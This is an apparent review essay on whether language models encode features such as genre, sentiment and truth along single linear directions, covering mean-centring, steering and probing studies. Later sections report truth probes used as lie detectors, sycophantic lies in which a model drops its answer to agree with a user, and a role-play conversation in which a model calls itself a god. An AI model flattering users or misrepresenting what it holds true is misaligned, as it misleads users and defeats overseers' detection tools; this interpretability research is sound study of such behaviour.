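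If this holds up, it is encouraging, because the larger model represents a feature more consistently across contexts. It also conflicts with Jorgensen's argument earlier in the thesis that a larger model is under less pressure to use one direction for a feature everywhere, because it has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. He estimates that at least 3,000 directions with pairwise cosines below 0.1 fit into the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, while at least $10^{26}$ fit into the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3.

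The evidence is weak, though, partly because the activations share an offset. If two activations share an offset of length 4 and each has a perpendicular remainder of length 3, their cosine is 16/25, or 0.64, even when they have nothing else in common. Jorgensen warns that the offset inflates the reconstruction scores, and the problem is probably worst for the reworded questions, because he used a single principal component for them. When the offset is large, that component lies close to the dataset's plain average, much of which is the offset. A high score alone is therefore not good evidence of a shared feature direction, although the order of the datasets within a layer can still be informative, since they all share the offset.

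The prompts also differ in format. Every prompt except the unfinished statement, including the two unrelated ones, marks the question with "Q:" and the answer with "A:". In GPT-2 small, these markers may have influenced the activations more than the meaning did. Jorgensen reaches much the same conclusion, suggesting that the small model relies on superficial similarities. But a model could represent "this is a question about genre" in exactly the same direction across prompts and still produce this result, if the vector for the format is longer.

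In GPT-2 XL, the activations in the last layer determine the next token, so two prompts that call for the same answer should have similar activations there, even if their earlier activations differed. All four genre questions call for a word such as "fantasy", and the unrelated prompts do not. The order in the last layer could therefore reflect similar outputs, even if the model represented the questions in different directions in its middle layers. Agreement in the middle layers, where researchers usually average and steer, would have been stronger evidence.

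### Testing the averaged vectors

The averaged vectors can be tested more directly. One way to interpret such a vector is to compute its dot product with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and list the tokens with the highest values. Jorgensen and colleagues give the top five for the three genres at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL ("sorce" and "exhilar" are pieces of words):

| | Fantasy | Science fiction | Sports |
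|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |
| Mean-centred | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant |

The plain averages give the same five words in the same order across genres, while the mean-centred vectors are easy to tell apart. At layer 1, where XL's offset is still small, the plain averages differ between genres, but most of the words make little sense ("mine", "mad" and "Ard" for fantasy). Mean-centring helps there too, and the fantasy list then begins with "Elven", "warrior" and "jewel". Jorgensen cautions that the method is not rigorous, because it assumes the middle layers use the same directions as the token vectors, which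 is only partly true.

These lists are good evidence that the offset was obscuring something related to genre, but weaker evidence for the same-direction assumption, because they describe only the average and not the individual stories. An average of several different fantasy directions would presumably also be closest to words like "magical".

The stories were also very similar. Jorgensen and colleagues print three of the fantasy stories, chosen at random, and two of them open with "In a realm where dreams". All three contain some form of "enchant", and "enchanted" is the top word for the fantasy vector. The two sports stories they print contain "triumphant", "cheering" and "victorious", which are three of the top five words for sports. The vectors may capture GPT-3.5's stock vocabulary for each genre. A constant direction across such uniform stories is therefore weak evidence that the same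 direction would appear in a retold Greek myth or a 600-page novel.

Classification tests individual stories, not just their average. Jorgensen made a fantasy vector from some of the fantasy stories, with general web text as the baseline, and took its dot product with the activations for other fantasy stories, science-fiction stories, sports stories and more web text. He measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fantasy story scores higher than a randomly chosen text of another kind. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

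The best result in GPT-2 small was an AUC close to 0.95, which means the vector put about one pair in twenty in the wrong order. It came from the output of the tenth attention layer, which is added to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, attention outputs also scored higher on average than the residual stream, although the residual stream's scores were less erratic in the middle layers.

Most of the new fantasy stories therefore had a larger component along the average than the other texts did, as expected if they share a direction. But 0.95 is the best result from many layers and locations, and the new stories came from the same model and prompt as the old ones. The classifier can also work without much agreement between the stories' directions, as the earlier example of partial agreement showed.

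The thesis gives only a few examples as evidence from steering, and Jorgensen acknowledges that he did not evaluate steering systematically. In one example, GPT-2 small continued a sentence about a boy kicking a football with a trip to the gym. After a fantasy-minus-sports vector was added, the model wrote that the boy went to a lake and met a magical creature.

Later that year, Jorgensen and colleagues cut each story in half, had GPT-2 small continue it while they steered towards another genre, and counted words typical of each genre. In all three comparisons they show, steering made words from the target genre more frequent and words from the original genre less frequent. One vector therefore worked on many different story openings. However, they defined typical words as those found in only one of the three sets of GPT-3.5 stories, so a vector would score well even if it only promoted words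 GPT-3.5 tends to use in that genre.

They also steered GPT-2 small away from toxicity, using the first halves of toxic internet comments as prompts and separate classifiers to score the continuations. A mean-centred vector from 500 short "loving" texts reduced toxicity more than the plain average of the same texts did, and it raised positive sentiment more. A mean-centred vector from non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity but hardly made the text more positive.

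Their most precise numbers come from GPT-J-6B and six small tasks, such as giving the capital of a country, translating English words into French, and finding antonyms. They made a vector for each task by averaging the activations on prompts that contained examples of the task. They then added the vector to the activations while the model processed a prompt without examples, such as "England:", and checked whether it output "London". At layer 15, the average accuracy over the six tasks was 29.2% with plain averages and 45.7% with mean-centred ones. Most of the gain came from the capitals and the French translations, and the other four tasks improved only slightly.

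Mean-centring did not help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues had expected it to help most where the anisotropy was strongest, but differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict where it helped. So the offset at best partly explains why averages fail and why subtracting it helps.

The GPT-J result partly supports the same-direction assumption, because a single vector triggered the same task for many different inputs. If "name the capital" required an unrelated vector for each country, averaging could not have produced one that worked for several. But even with mean-centring, the model failed more than half the time. It may have used a different direction for those inputs, it may not have known the answer, or the added vector may have been too weak. An average accuracy isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

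### A direction for sentiment

Sentiment is a better test than genre because researchers have taken a direction found in one kind of text and tried it on other kinds. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) started with artificial film reviews in which only the adjective and the verb changed, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". They recorded the activations on 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives and used several methods to look for a sentiment direction.

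One method was the difference in means. Another was k-means, which divides the activations into two clusters without using the labels. The direction then runs from one cluster's centre to the other's. A third method was a linear probe. The last was distributed alignment search, which swaps the component along a candidate direction between a positive and a negative review, and adjusts the direction until the swap changes the model's answer as much as possible.

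In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference in means had a cosine of 0.99 with the probe, 0.87 with the direction from the search and 0.83 with the one from k-means. A random direction scored about 0.01. The methods agreed less in some other models, and in StableLM-3B the cosine between the search and k-means was only 0.30. High agreement gives some confidence in the methods, but they all used the same 60 adjectives, so it is no evidence that a model represents sentiment in the same direction in other texts.

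Tigges and colleagues tested whether the k-means clusters from adjectives could also classify other kinds of words. In GPT-2 small, the clusters classified the verbs in the toy reviews perfectly from layer 1 to layer 11. They did worse on adverbs in sentences about how a traveller walks, with accuracies between 50% (chance) and 84% before the last layer. Accuracy varied sharply between layers, from 58% at layer 5 to 84% at layer 6, but some of this variation is probably noise because the test sets were small. In GPT-2 medium, the best layer reached 95%.

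In the last layer of GPT-2 small, the clusters reached only 33% accuracy even on unseen adjectives. This fits Jorgensen's objection that the upper layers serve to predict the next token. After "this movie was incredible", the next token is a comma whether the review is good or bad.

Context can also change a word's position along the direction. In sentences such as "I don't like you", the activation on "like" was on the positive side after the first layer of GPT-2 small but on the negative side by later layers. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 examples with negation and found that the sign changed between layers 1 and 10 in at least 96% of them, whichever of three methods they used to find the direction. This is how a constant direction should behave, with the model changing the feature's strength and even its sign while the direction stays usable. The layer therefore matters for averaging,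 because at the first layer, sentences about things people don't like would contribute to a positive average.

The hardest test used real reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank is a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews with labels by human readers. Tigges and colleagues paired positive and negative phrases from it and ran Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, on one phrase of each pair. At a single layer, they replaced only the component along the sentiment direction with its value from the other phrase. These are the percentages of predictions that changed from positive to negative or the reverse, at the best layer for each method:

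| Direction, found on toy reviews | Toy reviews | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

Tigges and colleagues call the 53.5% a remarkable generalisation, which it is for a direction learned from a few dozen adjectives. The third row matters more for averaging, because the k-means direction is a difference between two averages. Its success rate fell from 73% on toy reviews to 15% on real ones. That is still far above the rate for a random direction, so toy and real reviews have something in common, but the averaged vector captured only a modest part of what changes the answer on real reviews.

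There are several possible reasons. The averaged direction may contain features of the toy sentences that have nothing to do with sentiment. Sentiment may also have a partly different direction in real reviews, and the search happened to find the part they share with the toy sentences. Or the search may have found an especially effective way to change the output rather than the direction in which the model normally represents sentiment. Tigges and colleagues warn that the search can overfit and push activations outside their usual range.

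The last of these explanations applies less to experiments that remove the direction, because they don't insert a value from another text. In Pythia-2.8b, removing the search's direction at every token and layer reduced accuracy on longer IMDB reviews from 100% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. (The test included only reviews the model had originally classified correctly.) On Treebank reviews with at least one comma, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one percentage point.

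Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered the accuracy by 18 points, and replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered it by 19. So nearly everything the commas contributed to the answer lay along a direction derived from adjectives. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but the model seems to use it to store a summary of the preceding phrase. The direction is the same on a comma as on "incredible", which is some of the best evidence in these experiments for the same-direction assumption.

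Tigges and colleagues also describe a direction, $c$, for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If $s$ is the sentiment direction, positive words have $c + s$ and negative words have $c - s$. Subtracting the mean of negative text from the mean of positive text cancels $c$ and leaves sentiment. Mean-centring positive text against general text, which is mostly neutral, gives roughly $c + s$. If $c$ and $s$ are perpendicular and equally long, that vector has a dot product of zero with $c - s$, so a probe made from it would score negative text the same as neutral text. When a feature has a natural opposite, text with the opposite feature is therefore a better baseline than general text.

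Tigges and colleagues leave open whether there is a single sentiment direction. They wonder if they found "merely the first principal component of directions used across different sentiment tasks", and suspect that sentiment splits into more specific features. To check, they let the search use more than one dimension, and the success rate on the Treebank fell to 49.0% with two dimensions and 39.4% with three. They take such results as support for a single common dimension. But the search learned the extra dimensions from toy reviews, so it could not have found any direction that appears only in real ones. Both sets of real text were film reviews, like the toy sentences, so the experiments did not test whether the direction would work as well on other kinds of text, such as complaints to a bank or letters of condolence.

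## Truth across topics, sentence forms and a conversation

Truth allows a broader test of the same-direction assumption than sentiment does. Researchers can write true and false statements about almost anything, in almost any sentence form, and check the labels against an atlas or a dictionary. A probe that worked on every kind of statement could also have a practical use as a lie detector.

### Cities, Spanish words and numbers

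Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether language models have a single representation of truth for statements that differ in topic and structure. They limited "truth" to simple, uncontroversial factual claims and built each dataset from a single template. One dataset contains statements that a city is in a certain country, another that a Spanish word has a certain English meaning, and two more that one number is larger or smaller than another. In other datasets, the statements are negated with "not" or joined in pairs with "and" or "or". They also used three messier datasets from earlier work. They tested the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2.

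A probe for truth could easily detect likely text instead, since "Paris is in France" is both true and likely. Negated statements help separate the two. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations. For the Spanish statements, it was 0.95, and for their negations −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also made a control dataset of texts that contain no factual claims and end in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token.

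To find out where the models store the truth of a statement, Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2-13B whether the city of Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations on the statement's last word and full stop moved the answer towards "true". The model seems to summarise the statement there, much as Pythia summarised phrases of film reviews at the commas, so they took their activations from the full stop. LLaMA-2-70B summarised statements about cities at the full stop, but not statements about Spanish words. Collecting activations from one fixed token can therefore miss a feature stored elsewhere.

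Marks and Tegmark compared three ways of finding a truth direction. The first takes the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, $\theta$. The second fits a linear probe by logistic regression. The third, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels and looks for a direction that puts statements and their negations far apart. They distrusted logistic regression because it finds the best boundary between the two classes, which does not always give the direction of the feature. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the activations vary within a class, logistic regression finds $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$. This direction is tilted away from any other feature whose direction overlaps with that of truth.

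The directions transferred well. Probes trained with any of the three methods on number comparisons ("larger" and "smaller" together) classified the Spanish statements with more than 95% accuracy in the 13B and 70B models, even though the two datasets share almost no vocabulary. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability diverge, so the truth probes must have detected something other than plausibility.

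For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark gave the models a Spanish statement and asked whether it was true. They added the direction to the activations at the end of a false statement and measured how far this moved the answer towards "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in the answer "true" as it was for true statements.

| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means |
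|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The difference in means had the larger effect in every row, although the probes from the truth datasets classified the Spanish statements about equally well. This supports averaging. The last row is a reason for caution, because a direction from text without any factual claims worked almost as well as the truth directions. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because the truth of the Spanish statements is strongly correlated with their likelihood (0.95). The same test on negated statements would have separated truth from plausibility better.

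Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent truth more abstractly. In plots of the number comparisons, the 7B model's activations clustered by superficial properties, such as whether the statement contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" comparisons. In the 70B model, they separated along the same direction for both kinds of comparison. Probes also generalised better in the larger models.

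Some of Marks and Tegmark's results don't fit this trend. In the 70B model, the difference in means from cities and their negations classified other datasets poorly, which they could not explain. The causal results in the table also show no clear trend with size. The "larger and smaller" direction had a much greater effect in the 70B model than in the 13B model, but the directions from cities alone and from "larger than" alone had slightly less effect. The plots and the probes do support the claim about size, though all three models came from a single family.

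### What "not" does to the direction

Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that a truth classifier trained on ordinary statements can fail on statements with "not" added. Marks and Tegmark found a geometric counterpart in the activations of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned in later layers.

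A square helps to show how this can happen. Let the horizontal position stand for truth, with true statements on the right and false ones on the left. Let the vertical position stand for whether the statement would be true without any "not", with "yes" at the top. Four statements then occupy the four corners:

- "Paris is in France" is at the top right.
- "Paris is in Japan" is at the bottom left.
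- "Paris is not in Japan" is at the bottom right.
- "Paris is not in France" is at the top left.

Ordinary statements go from false at the bottom left of the square to true at the top right, while negated statements go from false at the top left to true at the bottom right. These two directions are perpendicular, so a probe trained on ordinary statements gives true and false negated statements the same score. The horizontal axis still separates true from false for both kinds of statement, with false on the left and true on the right.

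Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted this structure to real activations. They approximate the activation for a statement on topic $i$ as

$$\mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average activation, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ is the horizontal axis of the square. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ is the vertical axis, because $\tau p$ equals 1 exactly when the statement would be true without its "not". This second direction need not represent truth at all. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that a model might represent "close association", such as the one between Beijing and China, which goes with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

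The step from false to true is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for ordinary statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. If the two directions are perpendicular and have lengths $g$ and $h$, the cosine between these steps is

$$\frac{g^2 - h^2}{g^2 + h^2}$$

The cosine is −0.6 when $t_P$ is twice as long as $t_G$, 0 when they are equally long, and 0.6 when $t_G$ is twice as long as $t_P$. The sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers could therefore arise simply because $t_G$ grows relative to $t_P$, without any rotation of the truth direction.

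Later measurements fit this account. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% and $t_G$ about 10%, which gives a cosine of about −0.58 by the formula above. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed in the same family of models, both explained about 33%, so the cosine is 0. By the middle layers, $t_G$ dominated. Probes trained on ordinary city statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes trained in the middle layers transferred well. Poulis and colleagues infer that the model represents truth with this two-dimensional structure only at one stage of its processing.

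For averaging, this is a problem of unbalanced data, like the men and women in White's photographs of smiling faces. Suppose a share $q$ of the statements are ordinary and the rest negated, with as many true as false statements in each group. The difference in means is then

$$2\,t_G + 2(2q-1)\,t_P$$

If all the statements are ordinary, the average is proportional to $t_G + t_P$. If 80% are ordinary and the rest are negated, it is proportional to $t_G + 0.6\,t_P$. With equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, $t_P$ cancels and the average recovers the general direction. So negation doesn't violate the same-direction assumption if $t_G$ is the same for both kinds of statement.

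Bürger and colleagues tested that with six topics, including the chemical symbols of elements, the classes of animals and the home countries of inventors. They learned $t_G$ from five topics and tested it on the sixth. In LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUC near 1 on most topics, whether or not the statements contained "not". The direction $t_P$ had an AUC near 1 on ordinary statements and near 0 on negated ones, as the formula predicts. They found similar structures in five other models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

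Their lie detector, which combines $t_G$ with a threshold that depends on negation, classified 93.9% of statements on unseen topics correctly, compared with 92.2% for a balanced difference in means and 94.6% for logistic regression. For a harder test, they put LLaMA3-8B in role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and sorted its replies by hand into lies and truthful answers. On the 104 unambiguous replies, their detector was right 93.8% of the time, the difference in means 90.5% and logistic regression 79%. The difference in means therefore transferred better than logistic regression to scenarios quite unlike the training statements, provided the training data were balanced.

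Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or statements translated into German, did not reveal a third important direction. But the two directions account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. They explain over 60% only after one subtracts each topic's mean and averages its true and false statements separately. As with the word "bank", a component that is small in each activation becomes prominent in an average.

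Each topic also has its own features that correlate with truth. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, they could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction that did so failed on other topics. A difference in means from city statements alone would include this local component, which is a reason to average over many topics. The offset also varied with the topic. The detector misclassified about 200 city statements, all of them false, even though $t_G$ ranked every true statement above every false one. These errors came from the threshold, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that a direction has changed.

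"Larger" and "smaller" are opposites without any "not", and in LLaMA3-8B true and false number comparisons separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. The opposite directions that Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B must therefore come from something other than negation. One candidate is a feature such as "the first number is larger", which correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. If so, a researcher could balance "larger" against "smaller" just as one balances ordinary against negated statements. But they would first have to notice this feature, and a dataset with more varied sentences could contain many others like it.

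### Correct answers to questions

The title of *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, by Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), nearly contradicts that of *Truth is Universal*. They had the model write its own answers to questions, instead of giving it finished statements, and had another language model judge the answers against reference answers. Their probes used the activation at the end of an answer to predict whether it was correct. The seven datasets covered general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), questions about a given passage (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

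Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere, with biology and arithmetic the most isolated. In Qwen, most cosines between probes were below 0.5, but the cosine between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes was above 0.7. Pairs with higher cosines tended to lose less accuracy on transfer (correlation 0.59). When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, it classified as correct an average of 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones. Random classification would give equal shares. In the worst fifth of cases, the probe accepted at least 69% of the wrong answers.

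Other models also show low cosines. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no cosine exceeded 0.31 and most were between −0.17 and 0.17.

"Orthogonal" overstates how much the directions in the first set of results differ. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space rarely have a cosine above 0.05. A cosine of 0.4 therefore shows substantial agreement, though it may still be too low for a probe to transfer.

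Probes fitted by logistic regression can also point in different directions, and transfer poorly, when the feature's direction is the same. Marks and Tegmark showed that such a probe approximates $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\theta$ is the feature's direction and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the other variation in the dataset. For example, suppose correctness shifts the activation by (2, 0) in two tasks, and both coordinates have a variance of 1 within each class, but their correlation is 0.8 in one task and −0.8 in the other. The probes then point along (1, −0.8) and (1, 0.8), with a cosine of only 0.22. If the variation is normally distributed, each probe has an AUC of 0.99 on its own task but only 0.80 on the other. The difference in means is (2, 0) for both tasks and has an AUC of 0.92 on each.

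Two further tests by Azizian and colleagues share this weakness. In the first, the best weighted sum they found of the six other tasks' probes still did worse than a probe trained on the target task. But a probe trained on the target task can also cancel out that task's own irrelevant variation, which the other probes weren't trained to do. In the second, they trained probes that use only some of the positions in the activation vector. Probes for tasks that transferred well shared over 30% of these positions, while most other pairs shared less than 15%. Since individual positions have no particular meaning, and several may carry similar information, two probes could use different positions to read the same feature.

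*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary cosine with one that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the differences in transfer between pairs of datasets, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The activations, taken from Llama-3.3-70B, had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation was in fewer than 100, so whether two probes agreed in the rest hardly affected what they did.

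Probes still transfer poorly, whatever the geometry, and much of the disagreement with *Truth is Universal* does seem to come from the difference between judging statements and answering questions. When a model gets a question wrong, it often has not learned the right answer, and it may represent its wrong answer as true. A probe that predicts correctness then has to rely on signs of uncertainty or difficulty, which could well differ between a biology question and an arithmetic question. Marks and Tegmark explicitly excluded correct question answering from their definition of truth, and Poulis and colleagues treat the truth of an input and the correctness of an output as separate subjects.

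But the difference doesn't explain everything, because Poulis and colleagues used only finished statements and still found limits. Their probes could first read truth in the early to middle layers for single facts about cities, but only much later for sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and for statements about how many of five cities are in a given country. Probes generalised much worse when a statement took a few steps to check. Instructing the model to assess the statement's correctness also changed the probe's direction and could improve transfer between factual tasks. So even for statements, the evidence for a shared direction comes mainly from facts the model can simply recall.

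Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty, using statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in a work of fiction, or as descriptions of ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one kind worked on the other four. They failed (AUC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They also failed when the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on data from this pretence had an AUC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance.

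A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that training on a single kind of statement fails to isolate the general ones. They may be right, but the joint probe doesn't establish this, because one probe can succeed on several datasets by adding up separate directions, as in the earlier example with news and dialogue. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, as one would expect if the joint probe were adding up separate directions. Steering with the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering with the specialised directions increased it. Averaging over many kinds of truth may therefore produce a vector that works well for detecting truth but not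 for steering.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model would have a general truth direction. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model can predict text better if it tracks whether the text so far is true or false. A one-layer transformer trained on artificial data of this sort first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly. If real models learn the direction for this reason, it serves to predict what the text will claim next, and what a model represents as true could change with the speaker.

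### The direction over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, kept the questions fixed and changed what came before them. They mainly used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions about the model itself and about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so the activations show how it represents both correct and incorrect answers. They recorded the activation on the answer token and fitted a logistic regression to predict from it whether the answer was factually correct.

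They summarise the result with a margin,

$$\sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the other one. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores change places, it adds −3. A negative margin means that the probe tends to rate the wrong answers as more factual.

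In a simple prompt, the user declared that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The prompt then gave two examples, one of which put all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. After this prompt, the factuality probe rated the false answers to new science questions as more factual than the true ones. A probe for ethical behaviour reversed in the same way, and so did both probes in Qwen3 14B. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these probes had found something closer to "the answer that is called for here" than to factuality, though the two usually coincide. So they added opposite-day prompts to the training data, with the labels still based on the facts, and obtained a direction that worked with and without the instruction. As with negation, a second feature correlated positively with truth in one kind of input and negatively in the other, and training on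 both kinds removed it from the direction.

They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced. One, from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model holds forth on the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. During both, the factuality margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. The margin for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", turned negative. The answers that Gemma itself favoured changed along with it, as the percentages of correct answers show:

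| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra result is the more informative one, because the factual answers to questions about a model's consciousness are open to dispute.

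Lampinen and colleagues explain the pattern as role play. A conversation can put the model in the role of a mystic, who has unusual views on chakras but no particular view on sound in a vacuum. Several of their controls fit this explanation. In a script where two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the representations switched back and forth with the speaker. When the user asked the model to write a science-fiction story, so that the same ideas appeared in plainly fictional text, the margin changed much less. They also added an exchange after the chakra conversation in which the user revealed that it was an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier answers. This partly restored the margin for the chakra questions.

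The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so it does not depend on another model's words. Factuality became readable about a third of the way up the layers, and the reversal was present in nearly all layers from there on. Contrast-consistent search gave similar reversals, though it was less reliable and often misjudged even general facts after a long conversation. However, the experiments used few conversations. Qwen3 also answered the consciousness questions no better than chance to begin with, so only the opposite-day result has support from a second family of models.

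The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed hardly any change. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the smallest model may be worse at using a long context.

### Did the direction move?

The reversals have two possible explanations. The model may represent truth along $f$ for some inputs and along $-f$ for others, or it may represent truth along $f$ throughout and have changed its assessment of the statement. For a single statement, both explanations give the same vector, because a strength of −1 along $f$ equals a strength of 1 along $-f$. Only the first violates the same-direction assumption, which allows the strength to change sign, as it did for sentiment when GPT-2 processed "I don't like you".

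The general questions are the best evidence that the model's assessment of the chakra claims changed, rather than its truth direction. When Lampinen and colleagues asked these questions after the same conversation, the original direction still separated true from false answers. If the conversation had reversed the truth direction as a whole, the answers about sound in a vacuum would have switched sides too. The direction could still have reversed for chakras only, but a simpler explanation is that the model, in its role, now treats different claims about chakras as true, especially since its own answers changed in the same way.

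This is not conclusive, because the margin measures only the component along the original direction. The difference between "Yes" and "No" on chakra questions might now lie mostly along a new direction with a small negative component along the old one. One could check this by fitting a new direction to the chakra questions at the end of the conversation, with labels based on the facts, and comparing it with the old one. A cosine near −1, with general questions unchanged, would mean a reversed assessment. A cosine near 0 would mean the model had started to represent truth on this topic differently. Lampinen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

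Their steering experiment is harder to explain with a constant direction. They fitted a separate direction, again using both normal and opposite-day prompts, to predict at the token before the answer whether the right answer is "yes". Adding this direction made Gemma answer "yes" more often, as intended, both without a conversation and after the consciousness conversation. After the chakra conversation, adding it made "yes" less likely for the chakra questions. The direction may have changed meaning only in the chakra conversation, or the later layers may have responded to it differently there. On opposite day, for example, a model that represents "the real answer is yes" should say "no", and something similar may have happened once Gemma had taken on a role in which it got every chakra question wrong. Lampinen and colleagues stress that this direction comes from a different token, so the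 experiment does not directly test the factuality direction from their main results.

If the model's assessment is what changes, conversations like these do little harm to the averages. Suppose 10% of the statements in a dataset come from such conversations and the researcher labels them by the facts. The difference in means then gets shorter but keeps its direction, as in the earlier example of opposite directions. The problem arises when someone uses the direction as a lie detector. It would classify the mystic's claims about chakras as true, because it tracks what the model treats as true in its current role, which can differ from the facts and from what the same model would have answered at the start of the conversation.

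## Steering vectors for behaviours, and how far single prompts agree with the average

Many steering vectors are meant to change a model's behaviour, such as whether it flatters its user or accepts being modified, rather than a property of the text such as genre, sentiment or truth. A popular way to make them is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2024. It takes the difference in means over pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. Each pair gives its own estimate of the behaviour's direction, so researchers can check how well single prompts agree with the average.

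### One question with two answers

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, explains the method with a question about impatience. The prompt offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Option A is the 100 dollars and option B is the 10 dollars. The researcher runs the model on this prompt twice, once with the answer "B" already filled in and once with "A", and records the activation on the letter both times. Subtracting the activation for the patient answer from the one for the impatient answer gives a difference $d_i$. The steering vector is the average over many such questions:

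$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i$$

Adding a multiple of $s$ to the activations on a new question should make the model more likely to choose the impatient answer.

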